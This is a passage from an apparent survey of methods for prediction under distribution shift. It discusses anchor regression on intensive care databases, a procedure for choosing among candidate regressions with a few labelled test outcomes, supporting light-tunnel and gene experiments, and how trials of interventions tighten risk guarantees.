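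Sola and colleagues conclude from simulations and single-cell data that it is crucial to protect against shifts of limited strength rather than arbitrarily strong ones. This makes the choice of γ important.

A fair test requires choosing γ without using outcomes from the test environment. In their comparison of methods for anti-causal prediction, Saengkyongam and colleagues also include an oracle version of their mean penalty, with γ tuned directly on the test environment. Nobody could use this version in practice, but it helps separate two possible reasons for a poor result. If even the oracle does badly, the penalty covers the wrong directions, but if only the ordinary version does badly, γ was chosen poorly.

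The other methods in the comparison are ridge regression on the pooled data, anchor regression, DRIG and GroupDRO, which minimizes the largest error over groups of training data. Saengkyongam and colleagues chose two applications in which the outcome causes the inputs. One uses a light tunnel, an apparatus in which researchers can change the light source and other components and record the effects on sensors. The other predicts stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat, from physiological signals. The light tunnel allows a more direct test of the theory because researchers control the interventions, whereas with patients one has to assume that differences between them affect the signals as the model requires.

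### Intensive care databases

Hospitals do not report whether their shifts are seen or unseen. The intensive care study by Londschien and colleagues is closer to this situation than the gene experiment, because nobody designed the differences between its databases. It uses about 10 million observations and four prediction tasks:

- circulatory failure within eight hours,
- acute kidney injury within 48 hours,
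- the logarithm of lactate four hours ahead,
- the logarithm of creatinine 24 hours ahead.

In large comparisons, methods for prediction in new environments have often shown little or no benefit over ordinary training, including on intensive care data. Londschien and colleagues found that anchor regression and anchor boosting did improve predictions for databases outside the training data, especially for those that differed most from the training databases. The methods also seemed to work when the theory's assumptions were violated, such as when the anchor was not truly exogenous.

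The linear theory only partly explains the results, because its guarantee covers only a small part of the possible shifts. With the database as the anchor, the average inputs of the six training databases differ in at most five directions, while each task has between 100 and 200 inputs. If a new hospital differs from the training hospitals mainly in the ways they already differ from one another, but more strongly, anchor regression should help most where the difference is largest. The results fit this explanation, but better prediction alone cannot show that the shifts stayed in the training span.

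This may also be why anchor regression helped here but did worse than least squares in the gene experiment. Hospitals share equipment suppliers, treatment guidelines and types of patients, so their differences may follow common patterns. For the gene experiment, however, Kostin and colleagues chose test knockdowns that act on different genes from the training knockdown.

Londschien and colleagues also varied the number of patients from the new hospital whose outcomes were available for training, and they describe three regimes. With very few such patients, the model from the other hospitals works best unchanged. With more, it works best to refit that model using the new hospital's data. With enough local patients, a model trained only on them does best, and data from the other hospitals no longer helps.

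The third regime can begin with fewer than 100 local patients, as it did at the children's hospital described in the background section. Londschien and colleagues also cite earlier work on these databases in which quadrupling the external data improved performance about as much as doubling the local data.

### What a few labelled outcomes add

A few labelled patients can be enough to distinguish the causal world from the confounded one, as in the two-drug example, and also to choose between fitted predictors. In the reference hospital, a regression on both drugs gives the coefficients (1.5, 1), and a regression on drug 1 alone gives (1.5, 0). If a new hospital shifts the dose of drug 2 with second moment 9, the two-drug regression has the lower risk by 10 in the causal world, and the one-drug regression has the lower risk by 8 in the confounded world. In each world, the better predictor is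 close to optimal, and the difference in risk is so large that a few labelled patients are usually enough to tell which one to use.

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study this kind of choice in general. They use the training data to fit linear regressions on many subsets of the inputs, then use n labelled observations from the test environment to choose among them. Causal knowledge can shorten the list of candidates. With only one test distribution, the worst case over a set of shifts no longer matters.

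Their procedure has three steps:

1. Split the labelled test sample into two halves and fit a new regression to the first half. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ too much from those of this regression. If no candidate is left, use the new regression.
2. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that performs nearly as well as the best of them.
3. Discard the candidates whose predictions differ too much from the average, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

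If step 3 would discard all the remaining candidates, the procedure returns the one closest to the average. Step 1 protects against negative transfer, which means doing worse than one would by ignoring the training data.

The main theorem compares the result with the best linear predictor for the test environment. Suppose the training data are unlimited, and call the difference in test risk between a candidate and the best candidate its margin. With high probability, the excess risk of the procedure is at most the smaller of

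- a constant times d/n, where d is the number of inputs, which is the usual rate for a regression on the test sample alone, and
- the excess risk of the best candidate, plus the largest margin that is too small for the procedure to detect.

When the best candidate is nearly optimal, the undetectable margins are at most of order (log K)/n, where K is the number of candidates left after step 1 and n is the number of test observations. Choosing the candidate with the smallest error on the test sample has a general guarantee of order √((log K)/n). With 512 candidates and 600 observations, these are about 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

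The theorem requires a sample size of at least order d log d, so it does not cover the smallest samples, but this minimum does not depend on the target accuracy. An ordinary regression needs about d/ε observations to reach excess risk ε. If one candidate already has excess risk that low and the others are clearly worse, the procedure can reach the same accuracy with far fewer observations.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues also prove that the dependence on the margin is unavoidable. If the risks of two candidates differ by a margin Δ and the sample is much smaller than 1/Δ, any rule that selects one of them has a fixed positive chance of selecting the worse one in some cases, even with unlimited training data. A similar limit applies to methods that may combine the candidates or fit a new predictor, with an excess risk of at least Δ/8. A small margin is hard to detect, but selecting the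 worse candidate then adds only Δ to the risk.

None of this helps if every candidate is poor. In the reversed world, where drug 2 lowers the marker, even the better of the two regressions has a risk of 10.75, while the best possible risk is 4.35. The procedure must then use the regression fitted to the new hospital's patients, so the number of patients needed again depends on the number of inputs.

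### Margins grow with the shift

A simulated example by Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues shows when the choice among candidates is easy. Two inputs, X₁ and X₂, cause Y, and two others, X₃ and X₄, are effects of Y:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + U,  X₃ = Y + U₃,  X₄ = Y + U₄.

X₁, X₂ and the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The test environment raises the averages of X₁ and X₂ by t and adds t to the equation for X₃, but leaves the equation for X₄ unchanged. The table shows the risks of four regressions fitted to unlimited training data.

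| Shift t | All four inputs | X₁, X₂ and X₄ | X₁ and X₂ | X₁ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 0.5 | 1 | 18 |

The regression on all inputs is best until t reaches about 1.2. Beyond that, dropping X₃ is better. The regression on the two causes is stable, but it is never the best of the four because it omits the useful information in X₄.

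Suppose the training environments differ only in the average of X₁. An invariance test then accepts every subset of inputs that contains X₁, including the full set of four. ICP keeps only the input these subsets share, X₁, which gives the worst predictor in the table. Keeping all the accepted subsets is more useful, because the best predictor for each t uses one of them. We can identify that subset using labelled outcomes from the test environment, but not from the training data.

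With four labelled observations, the procedure did well for small and large shifts but had trouble with medium ones, especially when the list of candidates was longer. Using eight observations reduced this problem considerably. When the shift was large, the procedure came close to the best stable predictor even without causal knowledge, with all 16 subsets as candidates.

The same pattern holds in linear models without hidden confounding when the shifts are additive. Apart from exceptional parameter values, a candidate's risk either stays the same or rises in proportion to t² for large t. A sample of order log K/t², where K is now the length of the whole list, is then enough to rule out the unstable candidates, provided it also meets the theorem's minimum. A larger t does not make the stable candidates easier to tell apart. In the table, the regressions with and without X₄ differ by 0.5 for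 every t.

Causal knowledge does not always shorten the list of candidate subsets much. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues construct a model in which the causal graph is known and only one input's mechanism can change, yet any list guaranteed to include the best subset must contain more than half of all subsets. With nine inputs, that is at least 257 of the 512.

### Labelled outcomes in real experiments

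Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested the procedure on the light tunnel. They predicted one sensor reading from the other recorded variables, with three training environments of 10,000 observations each and a test environment with an intervention absent from training. The predictor fitted to the pooled training data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and then ICP. The adaptive procedure reached a low error with few labelled test observations. As the sample grew, it also did better than selecting the candidate with the smallest error.

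A second experiment used photographs from inside the tunnel to predict the brightness of the light source. The training environments included changes in the camera's aperture and shutter speed, and the inputs were 512 features from CLIP, a pretrained image model. Ordinary training, invariant risk minimization and GroupDRO produced nearly identical predictors, all with large errors in the new environment. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues attribute this to training environments that were too similar and features that were very flexible.

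The adaptive procedure used 21 candidates, obtained by applying each of the three methods to all seven non-empty combinations of the three training environments. Of the methods that used labelled test data, only the adaptive procedure moved successfully from the best candidate towards the regression on the test sample as that sample grew. Selecting the candidate with the smallest error led to negative transfer, even though the regression on the test sample was one of the options. The results are averages over only five runs, compared with 50 for the sensor experiment.

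Another experiment used ten genes, with one as the outcome and the other nine as inputs. ICP rejected every subset of the inputs, probably because many unmeasured genes affect the measured ones and some relationships are nonlinear. All 512 subsets therefore remained as candidates. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues trained on the reference cells and three random knockdowns, and tested with 5 to 60 labelled cells from another knockdown.

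The test knockdown was the one with the largest change in the second moments of the inputs. This is a demanding test for a predictor that gets no labelled data from the new environment. But according to the paper's theory, larger shifts also tend to create larger margins, which make it easier to choose among candidates. Results from this environment may therefore overstate how much a few labelled outcomes help under an ordinary shift.

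The procedure also has two constants that determine how quickly it discards candidates. In the experiments on real data, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues set both from an estimate of the outcome noise in the labelled test sample. They say this choice performs best in practice but may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The experiments therefore support a less cautious version of the procedure than the one the guarantee covers.

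### Choosing the next intervention

Labelled outcomes from the test environment are available only after the shift has happened, but an analyst who can run an experiment beforehand could add a missing direction to the training span. Methods for choosing informative interventions exist. Kostin and colleagues suggest basing the choice on the worst equivalent model, but leave this to future work. The linear theory already shows some of what such a rule would have to consider.

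In the two-drug example, with the effect of drug 2 between −1 and 1 and a test shift of second moment 9, the best guarantee without a trial is a risk of 10.75. A large trial of drug 2 would determine its effect a. The best achievable risk would then be

0.75 + 0.9(1 − a)²,

which is at most 4.35. The trial therefore improves the guarantee whatever it finds.

When several drugs are untested, the benefit of testing one depends on how the analyst limits their effects. Suppose drug 3 is also untested, its dose may shift as strongly as that of drug 2, and the squared effects of the two drugs add up to at most 1. The shifts can then add up to 9 units of risk for a predictor that gives both drugs zero weight. If a trial shows that drug 2 has no effect, drug 3 could still account for all 9 units, so the guarantee does not improve. If the trial finds an effect of 0.8, the squared effect of drug 3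 can be at most 0.36, and the risk from its shift falls to at most 3.24.

This odd result occurs because the analyst limits the two effects jointly. If the analyst instead assumes that each effect lies between −1 and 1, the additional risk is up to 18 units, and a trial of either drug removes the uncertainty about that drug's 9 units.

The best trial also depends on where the predictor will be used. If the new hospital will change only the dosing of drug 3, a trial of drug 2 cannot improve the guarantee under separate limits, however uncertain drug 2's effect is. Unlabelled records of the new hospital's doses can therefore help choose the trial.
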